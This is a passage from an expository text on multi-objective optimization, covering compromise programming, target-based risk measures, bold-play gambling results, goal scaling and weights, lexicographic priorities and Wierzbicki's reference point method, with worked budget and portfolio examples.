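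With more than two quantities the ordering can fail, and Freimer and Yu constructed an example to show that their two-quantity results are "almost impossible" to extend. An intermediate answer can fall outside the two ends, as in the following purchase. Three departments each want 300 items, which cost 4, 9 and 10 apiece respectively. The full order would cost 6,900, but the budget is 4,600.

| Measure | Department 1 | Department 2 | Department 3 |
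|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 300 | 300 | 70 |
| Euclidean | 253 | 195 | 183 |
| Worst-case | 200 | 200 | 200 |

The second department gets 300 items under the sum measure, at one extreme, and 200 at the other extreme, but only 195 under the Euclidean measure. The sum measure puts the whole shortfall on the most expensive items, which are the third department's. The Euclidean measure makes shortfalls proportional to price, and the second department's items are almost as expensive as the third's. Someone who computed only the two extremes and promised the second department at least 200 items would break that promise by using the Euclidean measure.

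Later work found conditions that restore the ordering. *On the monotonicity of the compromise set in multicriteria problems* (Blasco Contreras, Cuchillo Ibáñez and colleagues, 1999) extends the two-quantity results to convex feasible sets with a smooth boundary of a kind common in production economics. *Computing compromise sets in polyhedral framework* (Blasco Contreras, Cuchillo Ibáñez and colleagues, 2000) does the same for a special flat-sided set. Both results belong to compromise programming, where the target is the ideal point. The three departments' target is not the ideal point, because each department could have had more than 300 items if the others had gone without.

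Even when the compromise set contains every answer from $p = 1$ upwards, the planner may want something outside it. In *Geometric compromise programming*, Salas-Molina, Pla-Santamaria and colleagues (2023) challenge the common assumption among compromise programmers that the best decision is very unlikely to lie outside the set. They consider the case $p = 0$, where the measure becomes, in the limit, the geometric mean of the shortfalls, provided the sum in the formula is replaced by an average. A geometric mean is zero if any of its terms is zero, so an outcome that fully attains one quantity counts as perfect, however badly it does on the rest.

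One study compares 18 investment portfolios scored from 0 to 1 on return and safety. The sum, Euclidean and worst-case measures all select a portfolio with a return of 0.71 and a safety of 0.73. The geometric measure selects the portfolios at the two ends of the list, one with perfect safety and the lowest return, and the other with perfect return and the lowest safety. No other portfolios on the list are farther from the compromise set.

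Salas-Molina and colleagues argue that some people do have such preferences. They borrow the example of a man who collects stamps and coins and gets little satisfaction from doing things halfway, so he would rather have a large collection of either than a modest collection of both. They concede that the measure then amounts to maximizing one quantity and disregarding the rest. The proposal is more convincing as a description of such people than as advice for a treasurer, but it does show that a planner can safely treat the compromise set as a boundary only after ruling out measures with $p$ below 1.

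The result also depends on whether the planner measures from the best values or the worst. If the planner measures from the worst by maximizing the geometric mean of the scores, a zero on either score makes the portfolio's mean zero. The planner then chooses the balanced portfolio again.

### Hit-or-miss measures under risk

When results depend on chance, the optimizer has to combine shortfalls across possible futures as well as across quantities. A common formula averages a power of the shortfall:

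$$R_\gamma = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(0,\, t - x)^\gamma\bigr].$$

With $\gamma = 1$ this is the expected shortfall, and with $\gamma = 2$ the expected squared shortfall. With $\gamma = 0$, every miss counts as 1 regardless of its size, so $R_0$ is the probability of missing the target. Minimizing $R_0$ therefore maximizes the probability of reaching the target.

Suppose the target is 100, and the choice is between a sure 60 and a 10 percent chance of 100 with nothing otherwise.

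| Measure | Sure 60 | 10% chance of 100 | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected shortfall | 40 | 90 | sure 60 |
| Expected squared shortfall | 1,600 | 9,000 | sure 60 |
| Probability of success | 0% | 10% | the gamble |

The gamble is worth 10 on average, while the alternative is a sure 60, which is certain to miss the target. Because the gamble is worth so much less on average, an optimizer prefers it only when $\gamma$ is below about 0.11. When the gamble is fair, such as an even chance of 100 or nothing against a sure 50, the optimizer gambles if $\gamma$ is below 1 and takes the sure amount if $\gamma$ is above 1.

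People often gamble in this situation. In *Managerial Risk Preferences for Below-Target Returns* (1980), Laughhunn, Payne and Crum estimated $\gamma$ for 224 business managers by offering choices such as a sure loss of 10 dollars or an even chance of losing 20 or nothing. They then varied the odds, keeping the average of both options equal, until the manager was indifferent. When the losses were not ruinous, 71 percent of the managers preferred risk below the target. When a possible loss was large enough to threaten the company with bankruptcy, 64 percent of the 75 managers who faced it switched to avoiding risk. The stakes were imaginary, so the percentages are a rough guide to what managers do with real money. The switch suggests that people who treat all misses alike stop doing so when one of them would be a disaster, whereas an optimizer with a fixed $\gamma$ of zero would continue to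 treat them alike.

*Dynamic Asset Allocation and Downside-Risk Aversion* (Berkelaar and Kouwenberg, 2000) works out what the formula implies for an investor who can trade continuously, wants a high expected final wealth and a low $R_\gamma$, and has no use for wealth above some cap. For any $\gamma$ from 0 to 1, the best plan has only three possible outcomes: the cap if markets do well, exactly the target if they do moderately, and nothing if they do badly. Wealth in bad markets is expensive to secure in advance, so the investor gives it up entirely to pay for reaching the target in other markets. With $\gamma$ above 1, wealth falls below the target gradually as markets worsen, but it still reaches zero in the worst of them. Berkelaar and Kouwenberg doubt that practitioners who adopt such measures to control risk realize they are encouraging gambling.

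### Bold play

Gambling offers a clear example of hit-or-miss behavior. A player has 50 dollars, needs 100, and can bet only on red at an American roulette wheel, where 18 of the 38 slots are red and a win pays the amount staked. The player stops after reaching 100 dollars or going broke. Betting all 50 dollars at once reaches the target with probability $18/38$, or about 47 percent.

Betting one dollar at a time looks more prudent. Let $f(x)$ be the probability of reaching 100 from $x$ dollars, $p = 18/38$ the probability of winning a bet and $q = 20/38$ that of losing it. After one bet the player has either $x + 1$ or $x - 1$, so $f(x) = p\,f(x+1) + q\,f(x-1)$, with $f(0) = 0$ and $f(100) = 1$. Siegrist, in *How to Gamble If You Must*, derives the solution, which for a start of 50 is

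$$f(50) = \frac{(q/p)^{50} - 1}{(q/p)^{100} - 1} \approx 0.005.$$

The cautious player succeeds about once in 200 attempts. Intermediate stakes give intermediate chances:

| Size of each bet | Chance of turning 50 into 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 37% |
| 25 | 45% |
| 50 | 47% |

The casino keeps about 5 cents of every dollar staked, on average. A player who stakes 50 dollars on a single bet loses 2.63 dollars on average. A player who bets one dollar at a time makes about 940 bets before the game ends, and the casino takes its share of each.

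Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved that no strategy beats *bold play* in this game when the odds favor the house. Bold play means staking everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. A player who starts with 25 dollars stakes all 25, then all 50 after a win, and reaches the target with probability $p^2$, about 22 percent.

The advice reverses if the odds favor the player. With 20 winning slots out of 38, a single bet of 50 dollars reaches the target 53 percent of the time, while repeated one-dollar bets reach it 99.5 percent of the time. The same measure therefore leads to extreme caution or extreme risk, depending on whether the chance of winning each bet is above or below one half. Predicting what a success-maximizing optimizer will do requires knowing the odds as well as the target.

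Even maximizing the chance of reaching the target does not always determine how an optimizer behaves. Siegrist shows that infinitely many other strategies do exactly as well as bold play against the house. A player with 60 dollars who wants 100 can stake 40, as bold play requires, or stake 10 and keep betting only the money above 50, risking the 50 only once the rest is gone. Both strategies give the same chance of reaching 100, but the second may take much longer.

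A limit on stakes can make bold play suboptimal. *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* (Schweinsberg, 2004) explains why. Suppose, for example, that the target is 100, no bet may exceed 30 and the player has 49. A bold player stakes 30 and, after losing, has 19. Three wins then lead to 38, 68 and 98, so the player needs a fourth. A player who stakes 29 and loses has 20, and three wins lead to 40, 70 and 100. If wins are rare enough, avoiding the need for a fourth is worth more than the extra dollar on the first bet. Schweinsberg proves that when the limit is an irrational fraction of the target, bold play is suboptimal from at least one starting point, however slightly the odds favor the house. It remains optimal when the limit is exactly a third of the target, a quarter, and so on.

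Investors face a milder version of the same pressure. *Optimal Investment to Reach a Financial Goal* (Liang, Strub and colleagues, 2026) studies an investor who wants to reach a sum of money as early as possible. In standard theory, investors hold less stock when its expected return falls or its price becomes more volatile. For this investor, the best plan can be to hold more stock when the expected return falls, and it may include some stock however volatile prices become. Holding only the safe asset would preserve the investor's wealth but guarantee missing the goal. A more impatient investor takes more risk, which raises both the chance of reaching the goal early and the chance of ending far below it.

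### When success is impossible

As long as some chance of success remains, a hit-or-miss measure gives the optimizer something to pursue, however reckless. Once there is none, every option has the same score. Campbell, Capponi and Parashar (2026) describe this situation in *Portfolio Choice with Competing Precautionary and Accumulation Goals*, a study of households whose savings goals pay off only if they are met in full. In their simplest model, a household makes one investment that goes up or down with equal probability and can at most double its wealth. For a goal of 100, the best possible chance of success is

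- 1 if the household already has 100 or more;
- 1/2 if it has at least 50 but less than 100;
- 0 if it has less than 50.

Campbell and colleagues note that every permitted portfolio is optimal in the last case. A household with $49 can keep its money or bet all of it and get the same score. The household with $50 has to risk everything to get its even chance.

The same problem arises for the treasurer, even though no risk is involved. If success means paying all three requests in full, every division fails, and keeping the whole 200 in the bank ties with $(0, 50, 150)$. Counting the requests paid in full is only slightly better. The treasurer can pay the first department or the second in full, but not both. After the first is paid, the remaining 100 is too little to pay any other request in full, so wasting it doesn't lower the count.

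The measure has to give some credit for partial results to restore a ranking among outcomes that miss the target. Liang and colleagues do this for investors with a deadline. An investor who misses the goal receives a reward that increases with the fraction funded by the deadline, so keeping 49 is better than losing it even when a goal of 100 can't be reached.

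## Setting units, weights and priorities

The sum, Euclidean and worst-case measures are calculated from the sizes of the shortfalls, so their results depend on the units. Under the sum measure, the builder with 120 dollars bought 12 tons of sand and no gravel. If the builder enters the gravel target as 9,000 kilograms instead of 9 tons, the same measure favors buying 6 tons of gravel and no sand. Ten dollars spent on gravel buys half a ton, which now reduces the total shortfall by 500, while ten dollars spent on sand buys a ton and reduces it by only 1.

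The builder can convert everything to tons, but many quantities have no common unit. González-Pachón and Romero give the example of adding "kilos of potatoes and pints of beer". Goal programmers therefore replace each shortfall $s_i$ with

$$\frac{W_i\, s_i}{K_i}.$$

The scaling factor $K_i$ has the same unit as the shortfall, so dividing by it removes the unit. The weight $W_i$ expresses how much the goal matters. Only the ratio $W_i/K_i$ affects the answer, so doubling a goal's scaling factor has the same effect as halving its weight. A planner who chooses scaling factors carelessly therefore also changes the relative importance of the goals.

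### Choosing a scale

González-Pachón and Romero suggest dividing each deviation by its target, which turns it into a percentage. Percentages are easy to explain and need no extra computation, but they fail when a target is zero and can mislead when it is close to zero. Suppose a plant aims for 1,000 tons of output and at most 0.1 tons of leaked solvent. A leak of 0.2 tons is 100 percent over the target, so it counts as much as producing nothing. If management tightens the leak target to 0.01 tons, the same leak counts 19 times as much as producing nothing, which may be far from what management intended.

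Percentages also need a meaningful zero. A one-degree miss on a target of 20 degrees Celsius is 5 percent, but in Fahrenheit the same miss is 1.8 degrees out of 68, or 2.6 percent.

Range scaling avoids both problems. It divides each shortfall by the difference between the quantity's best and worst values among efficient outcomes. *Effects of Objective Normalization on Regions of Interest* (Mogami and Tanabe, 2026) shows how much this can change the answer. In its example, the efficient outcomes for two costs lie on a straight line from $(0, 5)$ to $(0.5, 0)$, so the second cost has ten times the range of the first. The target is $(0.4, 6)$, which is easy to beat. The closest efficient outcome is $(0, 5)$, at one end of the line, in the original units and about $(0.15, 3.5)$ after range scaling.

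The effect is just as strong when the target cannot be reached. If distance is measured in the original units, the outcome closest to the ideal point, $(0, 0)$, is about $(0.495, 0.05)$, where the first cost is almost at its worst possible value. After range scaling, the closest outcome is the midpoint, $(0.25, 2.5)$.

Researchers have not agreed on which version to use. Of the ten earlier studies that Mogami and Tanabe list, six use the original units and four use range scaling. A planner who expects one version but runs a program built for the other may wrongly conclude that the program works badly.

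Range scaling is difficult because it requires the worst efficient value of each objective, which is generally harder to estimate than the best one, as Tanabe (2023) notes in *Investigating Normalization in Preference-based Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization Using a Reference Point*. For the eight efficient networks of Ehrgott and Tenfelde-Podehl, the three costs have ranges of 7, 5 and 5, but the pay-off table gives 3, 4 and 5. This error changes the network with the smallest sum of scaled distances from the ideal point from $(7,7,2)$ to $(6,5,5)$.

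Some search programs estimate the ranges from the candidates they are currently examining. Mogami and Tanabe tested one of these, R-NSGA-II, with and without its scaling step. They included four problems whose two objectives already had equal ranges, so correct scaling would have changed nothing. On three of the four, the average error was about 4 to 11 times as large with scaling as without. The program concentrates on outcomes near the target and stops examining the extremes, so it estimates the ranges poorly. Mogami and Tanabe conclude that closeness in the original units is much easier to compute. But if those units are arbitrary, finding the closest outcome accurately does not solve the planner's problem. If the ranges matter, the planner can calculate them before the search starts.

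Norm scaling uses the length of each goal's coefficient list as the scaling factor, so it needs neither a target nor a range. If profit is $3x + 4y$, where $x$ and $y$ are tons of two products, its factor is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. If labor is $8x + 6y$, its factor is 10. The calculation is automatic and works for a target of zero, but it depends on the units of the decision variables. Measuring the first product in kilograms shrinks its coefficients to 0.003 in profit and 0.008 in labor, and the factors become about 4 and 6. Labor's factor falls from twice profit's to one and a half times profit's, although nothing about the factory has changed.

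A planner can also choose a reference value for each quantity and divide by it. In *Multi-Objective Programming*, McCarl and Spreen (1997) use the example of a chair factory with goals for profit, idle labor and idle lathe time. They divide profit by $10,500 and each kind of idle time by the total hours available, so that all three are roughly between 0 and 1. These factors don't change when a target changes, but they depend on the planner's judgment of which amounts are comparable.

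### The budget in percentages

For the requests of 100, 200 and 300, the Euclidean and worst-case measures both gave $(0, 50, 150)$ when the treasurer measured shortfalls in money. Measuring each shortfall as a percentage of the request gives very different answers:

| Measure | Awards | Percentage shortfalls |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | (100, 100, 0) | 0, 50, 100 |
| Euclidean | (71, 86, 43) | 29, 57, 86 |
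| Worst-case | (33, 67, 100) | 67, 67, 67 |

One unit of money removes one percentage point from the first department's shortfall, half a point from the second's and a third of a point from the third's. To minimize the sum, the optimizer funds the first department in full, gives the second what is left, and gives the third nothing. The Euclidean measure makes the shortfalls in money proportional to the squares of the requests, in the ratio 1 to 4 to 9. They must add up to 400, so they are about 29, 114 and 257. The worst-case measure cuts every request by the same percentage.

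González-Pachón and Romero warn that unscaled shortfalls can bias the result towards goals with large targets, and the division based on shortfalls in money fits that pattern. Measuring shortfalls as percentages can create the opposite bias. The department that requested the most then gets the least under both the sum and the Euclidean measure.

Range scaling also gives the first department something. If no department may get more than it requested, the first award can be anywhere from 0 to 100 and the other two anywhere from 0 to 200, so the scaling factors are 100, 200 and 200. The Euclidean measure then gives about $(56, 22, 122)$, and the worst-case measure gives $(20, 40, 140)$. If the first department could use money beyond its request, its factor would also be 200, and the division would be the same as when shortfalls are measured in money. Norm scaling divides every shortfall by 1,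 so it gives that division too. The requests are already in the same unit, so the choice between money and percentages is about fairness. The treasurer has to decide whether a cut of 100 is the same sacrifice for a department that wanted 100 as for one that wanted 300.

### How a small change in a weight can flip the answer

Suppose that the treasurer uses percentage shortfalls and the sum measure, and considers the second department twice as important as the first and the third about three times as important. With weights of 1, 2 and $w$, the optimizer minimizes

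$$\frac{100 - x_1}{100} + 2\,\frac{200 - x_2}{200} + w\,\frac{300 - x_3}{300},$$

with no award above its request. One unit of money lowers this total by 0.01 if it goes to either of the first two departments and by $w/300$ if it goes to the third. With $w = 2.99$, the third department's reduction is just under 0.01, so it gets nothing. With $w = 3.01$, it is just over 0.01, and the third department gets all 200.

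At exactly $w = 3$, each unit of money does the same good in every department, so all divisions that spend the budget without exceeding a request tie. Weights of 1, 2 and 3 are proportional to the requests, so they cancel the percentage scaling and bring back the plain sum in money, which had the same tie. Near the tie, very different divisions have almost the same score. With $w = 2.99$, the best total is 3.990 and giving everything to the third department scores 3.997, so the optimizer moves the whole budget for a difference of less than 0.2 percent.

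Even with $w = 2.99$, the answer is not unique, because the first two departments still tie. A solver may return $(100, 100, 0)$, $(0, 200, 0)$ or anything in between.

The other measures respond gradually. Under a weighted Euclidean measure, where the weights multiply the squared percentage shortfalls, raising $w$ from 2.99 to 3.01 increases the third award from about 99.7 to 100.3. Under the weighted worst-case measure, the same change increases the award from 149.75 to 150.25.

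Nobody can say whether a department is 2.99 or 3.01 times as important as another. McCarl and Spreen note that weights are hard to discover and that using the same weight at every level of a goal may be questionable. González-Pachón and Romero mention deriving weights from pairwise comparisons, where the decision-maker judges how much more important each goal is than each other goal. These judgments give the planner a reasonable starting point but are too coarse to settle a case like the treasurer's. Equal weights do not remove the problem either. In *A practical weight sensitivity algorithm for goal and multiple objective programming*, Jones (2011) accepts them as a starting point when there is no firm preference, but calls them a somewhat crude basis for a final answer.

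### Strict priorities

A planner can avoid weights altogether by ranking the goals. *Lexicographic goal programming* works like alphabetical order, where the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters are the same. With one goal at each level, the optimizer solves a sequence of problems:

1. Minimize $s_1$. Call the result $s_1^*$.
2. Minimize $s_2$, subject to $s_1 \le s_1^*$.
3. Minimize $s_3$, subject to $s_1 \le s_1^*$ and $s_2 \le s_2^*$, and so on.

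Each step keeps only the options that did best in the steps before it. *Goal Programming Variants* (Jones and Tamiz, 2010) describes a higher goal as "infinitely more important" than a lower one, because no improvement in the lower goal can justify even a tiny loss in the higher one. Since the method never adds one level's shortfall to another's, it needs no scaling between levels. A planner who puts several goals on the same level still has to scale and weight them.

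Two priority orders for the budget lead to opposite results:

| Priority order | First step | Second step | Third step | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, second, third department | pays 100 | pays 100 | nothing left | (100, 100, 0) |
| Third, first, second department | pays 200 | nothing left | nothing left | (0, 0, 200) |

In the second case, the third department has top priority, and its request of 300 exceeds the budget. The optimizer gets as close to that request as it can by giving the department all the money. Half of the budget would fully satisfy the first department, but moving even 1 to it would raise the third department's shortfall from 100 to 101, which the method does not allow. The awards would be the same whatever the other two departments had requested. If the third department had requested 150, there would have been 50 left for the first.

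The weighted sum with $w = 3.01$ also gave $(0, 0, 200)$. A treasurer who chooses that weight thinking it is only slightly stronger than 3 has in practice given the third department strict priority over the whole budget.

In McCarl and Spreen's chair factory example, a low-priority goal is nearly met and then sacrificed to a higher one. The factory has four goals, in order of priority: a profit of at least 9,000 dollars, 30 hours of idle labor, 25 hours of idle lathe time, and a profit of at least 9,500 dollars. The first step reaches 9,000 dollars. The second reaches 30 hours of idle labor and leaves profit at about 9,482 dollars, only 18 short of the last goal. The third cuts the shortfall in idle lathe time from 20.6 hours to 4.3, but lowers profit to 9,000 dollars. The fourth cannot raise profit without worsening the result on a higher-priority goal, so profit stays 500 dollars short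 of the last goal.

When McCarl and Spreen give the same targets weights instead, profit is again 9,000 dollars, but the factory misses its labor target rather than its lathe target. It reaches the target of 25 hours of idle lathe time but has only about 25 hours of idle labor, short of the target of 30.

### Goals that never affect the answer

González-Pachón and Romero explain that a lower-priority goal becomes redundant when an earlier step has only one optimal solution. Every later step then has to return that solution, and the goals below are "mere ornaments". Redundancy is more likely when there are many levels, because each one removes options, and when goals call for exact values.

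Targets close to or beyond the ideal values have the same effect. If many options reach a modest target, the optimizer can use later goals to choose among them. If no option reaches the target, the first step gets as much of the top-priority quantity as possible, and often only one option does that.

Redundant priority levels were common in published models. *Redundancy in lexicographic goal programming* (Amador Hidalgo and Romero, 1989) examined 20 published applications and found that almost 26 percent of the priority levels had no effect on the result. According to González-Pachón and Romero, all but one of the applications had at least one redundant level, and about half had two or more. A reader of those models would have assumed that the analysts had taken every listed goal into account.

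### The case for and against strict priorities

The main defense is that some people do rank their goals and refuse to trade one for another. Jones and Tamiz mention safety goals measured in lives and financial goals measured in money, where ethics or politics may make a direct exchange rate unacceptable. The philosopher John Rawls also ranked principles of justice. In his account, which Whitfield quotes in *The Priority of Liberty*, a principle applies only once the earlier ones are fully met or irrelevant. Rawls saw an advantage in not having to balance the principles against each other. His rule is stricter than goal programming when the first principle cannot be fully met. Read literally, it would never get to the second principle, whereas goal programming moves on once it has made the first shortfall as small as possible.

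Critics object that strict priorities conflict with utility theory, which represents preferences by a single numerical score for each outcome. No such score can represent strict priorities when the quantities vary continuously. For every level $a$ of the top quantity, the outcome $(a, 1)$ would need a higher score than $(a, 0)$, which leaves a gap between the two scores. The gaps for different levels could not overlap, and each would contain a fraction. Every level would then have its own fraction, which is impossible because there are more real numbers than fractions.

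González-Pachón and Romero reply that this is no reason to reject the method outright. The conflict arises because strict priorities make preferences discontinuous, so the planner should ask whether the decision-maker's preferences really are discontinuous. If they are not, a weighted model is the better choice. McCarl and Spreen think that people will generally trade a little of one goal for enough of another, so they prefer weights. Their view seems right for the treasurer, who would hardly refuse to take 1 from a department with 200 to rescue one with nothing. It is less convincing for a safety limit, although even there someone who refuses every trade would spend any amount to prevent a tiny risk.

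Practitioners have moved from strict priorities towards weights. Jones and Tamiz report that 75 percent of applications published before 1990 used strict priorities and 25 percent used weights, compared with 59 percent and 41 percent from 1990 to 2000. They attribute the trend to the greater flexibility of weights and to decision-makers who wanted to compare goals directly. Faster computers may also have helped by making it easy to try many sets of weights.

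### Checking the settings

The easiest check is to enter one quantity in a different unit and solve again. If the plan changes, a scaling factor is missing or depends on the unit, as in the temperature example. Trying a second method of scaling shows whether the choice of method matters, though no calculation can determine which method is right. In the treasurer's case, under the Euclidean measure and with no award above its request, replacing percentages with range scaling cuts the second department's award from 86 to 22 and raises the third's from 43 to 122.

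Weights need a similar test. With equal weights on the percentage shortfalls, the sum measure gives $(100, 100, 0)$, and changing any single weight by less than a third does not change the plan. Weights of 1, 2 and 2.99 give the same plan, but an increase of less than half a percent in the last weight is enough to change it. Jones's algorithm runs this test systematically. It starts from the planner's own weights, or from equal ones, explores the range the planner finds plausible, and returns the distinct plans it finds. The treasurer can then compare $(100, 100, 0)$ with $(0, 0, 200)$, which is much easier than choosing between weights of 2.99 and 3.01.

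To find goals that don't affect the plan, the planner can remove each goal in turn and solve again. If the plan stays the same and the goal was fully met, there is usually nothing to fix. If the plan stays the same but the goal had a shortfall, something the planner listed as important has no effect on the plan. That goal may still matter under other conditions, so the planner should repeat the test with a larger budget or lower targets.

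One remedy is to split an ambitious top goal in two. If the third department needs 120 to function and would like 300, the treasurer can rank the 120 first and the 300 last. If the first department's request ranks second, the awards become $(80, 0, 120)$. Another remedy, described in the manual for FICO's Xpress solver, is to let a higher goal fall short of its best value by a set amount or percentage while the solver optimizes the next one. If the third department's request ranks first and the treasurer lets its award fall 10 percent below the maximum of 200, it gets 180 and the first department gets 20.

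## Ruling out results that could be improved at no cost

Weights and priorities determine which quantity an optimizer lets fall short first, but the optimizer can still choose an outcome when another option is better on every quantity. Suppose a planner wants as much as possible of two quantities, sets a target of $(6, 6)$, and can choose between $(5, 5)$ and $(9, 5.5)$. An optimizer that minimizes Euclidean distance from the target picks $(5, 5)$, which is about 1.41 away, over $(9, 5.5)$, which is about 3.04 away but offers more of both quantities. It makes the same choice if it minimizes the sum of the two absolute differences or the larger of them.

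### Why distance can mislead

Wierzbicki traces the problem to the use of a distance, which shrinks as a quantity rises towards its target but grows again once the quantity passes it. The option $(9, 5.5)$ exceeds the first target by 3, and this surplus increases its distance from the target. To guarantee an efficient outcome, a measure has to improve whenever any quantity improves, and a distance does not do this above the target.

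An optimizer can choose a result that could be improved at no cost even when its target is unreachable. *Aspiration/Reservation-Based Decision Support* (Ogryczak and Lahoda, 1992) gives an example with two objectives to be minimized, where the efficient outcomes lie on the straight line from $(1, 2)$ to $(2, 1)$. The target $(0, 3)$ is unreachable because the first objective cannot fall below 1. The closest attainable outcome is $(1, 3)$, which is wasteful because $(1, 2)$ has the same first value and a lower second one. The target is too strict on the first objective and too loose on the second, and minimizing the distance to it penalizes values that are better than the target.

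### Counting only shortfalls

The simplest fix is to count a surplus as zero shortfall, as the treasurer did with awards above a request. The shortfalls from $(6, 6)$ are then 1 and 1 for $(5, 5)$, but 0 and 0.5 for $(9, 5.5)$. The sum, Euclidean and worst-case measures all select $(9, 5.5)$.

A third option, $(7, 5.5)$, also has shortfalls of 0 and 0.5, so it ties with $(9, 5.5)$ on all three measures, even though choosing it gives up 2 units of the first quantity without gaining anything. If the target is out of reach, counting only shortfalls does rule out any outcome that another option beats on every quantity, because the better option would reduce every positive shortfall. If the target is reachable, counting only shortfalls no longer guarantees even this, since $(6, 6)$ and $(9, 9)$ both have no shortfall.

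The worst-case measure creates further ties. The options $(4, 4)$ and $(4, 5)$ both have a largest shortfall of 2, so the measure ranks them equally despite the extra unit in the second. Ogryczak (2001), in *On goal programming formulations of the reference point method*, calls this a serious flaw, because large practical problems usually have several solutions that minimize the largest shortfall, and a typical solver returns one of them essentially at random.

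### Moving the target beyond every outcome

In Zeleny's displaced ideal method, the target is at or beyond the ideal point, so no option can exceed it. Every increase in a quantity therefore shortens the Euclidean distance, which guarantees an efficient outcome. From a target of $(10, 10)$, the distance is 7.07 for $(5, 5)$, 5.41 for $(7, 5.5)$ and 4.61 for $(9, 5.5)$, so $(9, 5.5)$ is chosen without a tie. Wierzbicki first says that any distance works for this method, but later in the same paper he excludes the worst-case distance because it can still produce ties.

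His objection that people may then set only unrealistic goals matters in practice, because an unrealistic target can change which option is closest. Suppose the planner needs about 6 of each quantity and has the options $(5.9, 5.9)$ and $(9, 5.5)$. Counting only shortfalls, the first option is closer to $(6, 6)$, but the second is closer to $(10, 10)$ because that target no longer reflects that 6 is enough.

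The planner must also decide how far to move the target. Suppose the options are $(10, 0)$, $(0, 10)$ and $(4, 4)$. In Euclidean distance, $(4, 4)$ is closest to a target of $(10, 10)$, but the two extremes are closest to a target of $(100, 100)$. The switch happens at $(17, 17)$. All three options are efficient, but a planner who put the target far away to be safe might not expect to lose the balanced one.

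### Replacing the distance

The reference point method keeps the planner's own target and replaces the distance with an *achievement function*. For quantities where more is better, the optimizer minimizes

$$A(x) = \max_i\, w_i(t_i - x_i) + e\sum_i w_i(t_i - x_i),$$

where $t_i$ is the target, $x_i$ the value attained, $w_i$ a positive weight and $e$ a small positive constant. The difference $t_i - x_i$ is positive when a quantity falls short and negative when it exceeds its target, so a surplus lowers the score. Wierzbicki writes the function with the signs reversed and maximizes it, which gives the same choice.

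The outcome must be efficient. If the optimizer could raise one quantity without lowering another, the sum would fall and the maximum would not rise, so the score would improve. With equal weights of 1 and $e = 0.01$, the function breaks the tie between the last two options:

| Option | Distance from (6, 6) | Euclidean measure of shortfall | Achievement function |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.020 |
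| (7, 5.5) | 1.12 | 0.50 | 0.495 |
| (9, 5.5) | 3.04 | 0.50 | 0.475 |

If the problem is linear, the planner can still use linear programming, with the same extra variable $D$ as for the worst-case measure. It now minimizes $D$ plus $e$ times the sum, and $D$ may be negative.

The budget example shows how the method behaves when the target is unreachable, exactly reachable or easy to exceed. The requests remain $(100, 200, 300)$, the weights are equal, and the budget varies:

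| Budget | Awards | Lowest value of the function |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | (0, 50, 150) | 154 |
| 600 | (100, 200, 300) | 0 |
| 700 | (133, 233, 333) | −34.3 |

With 200, the division is the same as under the worst-case measure. With 600, every department gets exactly what it requested. With 700, the optimizer shares the extra 100 equally, whereas spending it would not improve the score of an optimizer that counts only shortfalls.

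*A Mathematical Basis for Satisficing Decision Making* (Wierzbicki, 1980) explains these cases with a boss who sets target levels and a staff who work out the plans. If the levels are out of reach, the staff propose efficient plans that match them as closely as possible. If the levels are just attainable, the staff must offer a plan that meets them exactly, even if they would have preferred another. If the levels can be exceeded, the staff may use their own judgment, but only about the surplus. The boss therefore keeps control without stating any preferences beyond the levels. In his 1998 paper, Wierzbicki contrasts this staff with one that follows Simon's rule of stopping at a satisfactory result and would "start gossiping over drinks" once it met the targets.

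Wierzbicki's earlier function, proposed in *The Use of Reference Objectives in Multiobjective Optimization*, did not always meet the second requirement. The optimizer minimizes $\rho$ times the squared shortfalls minus the squared distance from the target, with $\rho$ greater than 1. This equals $(\rho - 1)$ times the squared shortfalls minus the squared surpluses, and minimizing it gives an efficient outcome for any target, reachable or not. But suppose the target lies on a frontier where the two quantities trade one for one. Moving $h$ units from one to the other, starting at the target, changes the score by $(\rho - 2)h^2$. With $\rho = 1.5$ this lowers the score, so the optimizer moves away from a target it could have hit exactly.

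### Turning targets into weights

The displaced ideal and the reference point method are more closely related than they look. Suppose neither quantity can exceed 10, and the planner's target is $(8, 5)$. For the first quantity,

$$\frac{10 - x_1}{10 - 8} = 1 - \frac{x_1 - 8}{2},$$

and the same rearrangement works for the second, with 5 in place of 2. Wierzbicki uses this identity to show that minimizing the achievement function with target $(8, 5)$ and weights of $1/2$ and $1/5$ is equivalent to minimizing a weighted distance from $(10, 10)$, as long as the distance is the worst-case one with the same small sum added. A realistic target thus amounts to a set of weights on an unrealistic one. The planner states levels that mean something, and the program works out the weights.

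Besides the target, the planner can set a *reservation level* for each quantity, which the outcome should reach if at all possible. The weight on each quantity is then 1 divided by the gap between its reservation level and its target. Suppose the three departments could just manage on 20, 50 and 90. These amounts use 160 of the budget of 200, and the gaps between them and the requests add up to 440. With these weights, the remaining 40 covers one eleventh of each gap, so the awards are about $(27, 64, 109)$. The first department, which got nothing when all the weights were equal, now gets about 7 more than it needs.

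### How much loss a gain can justify

The constant $e$ determines how far the optimizer will go to help the quantity that is worst off. Take two equally weighted quantities, and suppose a change reduces the larger miss by $d$ but costs the other quantity $L$. If the first quantity remains the worse of the two, the maximum falls by $d$ and the sum changes by $L - d$. The score changes by

$$-d + e(L - d) = eL - (1 + e)d.$$

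This is an improvement as long as

$$L < \frac{1 + e}{e}\,d.$$

With $e = 0.01$, the optimizer accepts a loss of up to $101d$ on the better quantity to gain $d$ on the worse one. The maximum loss falls to $11d$ with $e = 0.1$ and to $2d$ with $e = 1$. As $e$ grows, it approaches $d$, the same one-for-one trade as under the plain sum.

The limit is also a guarantee about the outcome, called a *trade-off bound*. If an outcome minimizes the function with $e = 0.01$, no alternative gives the planner more than 101 units of one quantity for each unit lost on the other. Wierzbicki considers such a bound the most practical version of efficiency, because people seldom object to a tiny loss on one quantity if another improves greatly. With a target of $(6, 6)$, the worst-case measure selects $(5, 5)$ over $(4.99, 9)$. The achievement function with $e = 0.01$ selects $(4.99, 9)$, which gains 4 units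 of the second quantity for a loss of 0.01 of the first.

The bound applies to weighted quantities, so its value in the original units depends on the weights. If the treasurer divides each difference by the request, a unit of money counts three times as much for the department that asked for 100 as for the one that asked for 300. When the department with the smaller request is worse off, a gain of 1 for it can then justify a loss of up to 303 for the other.

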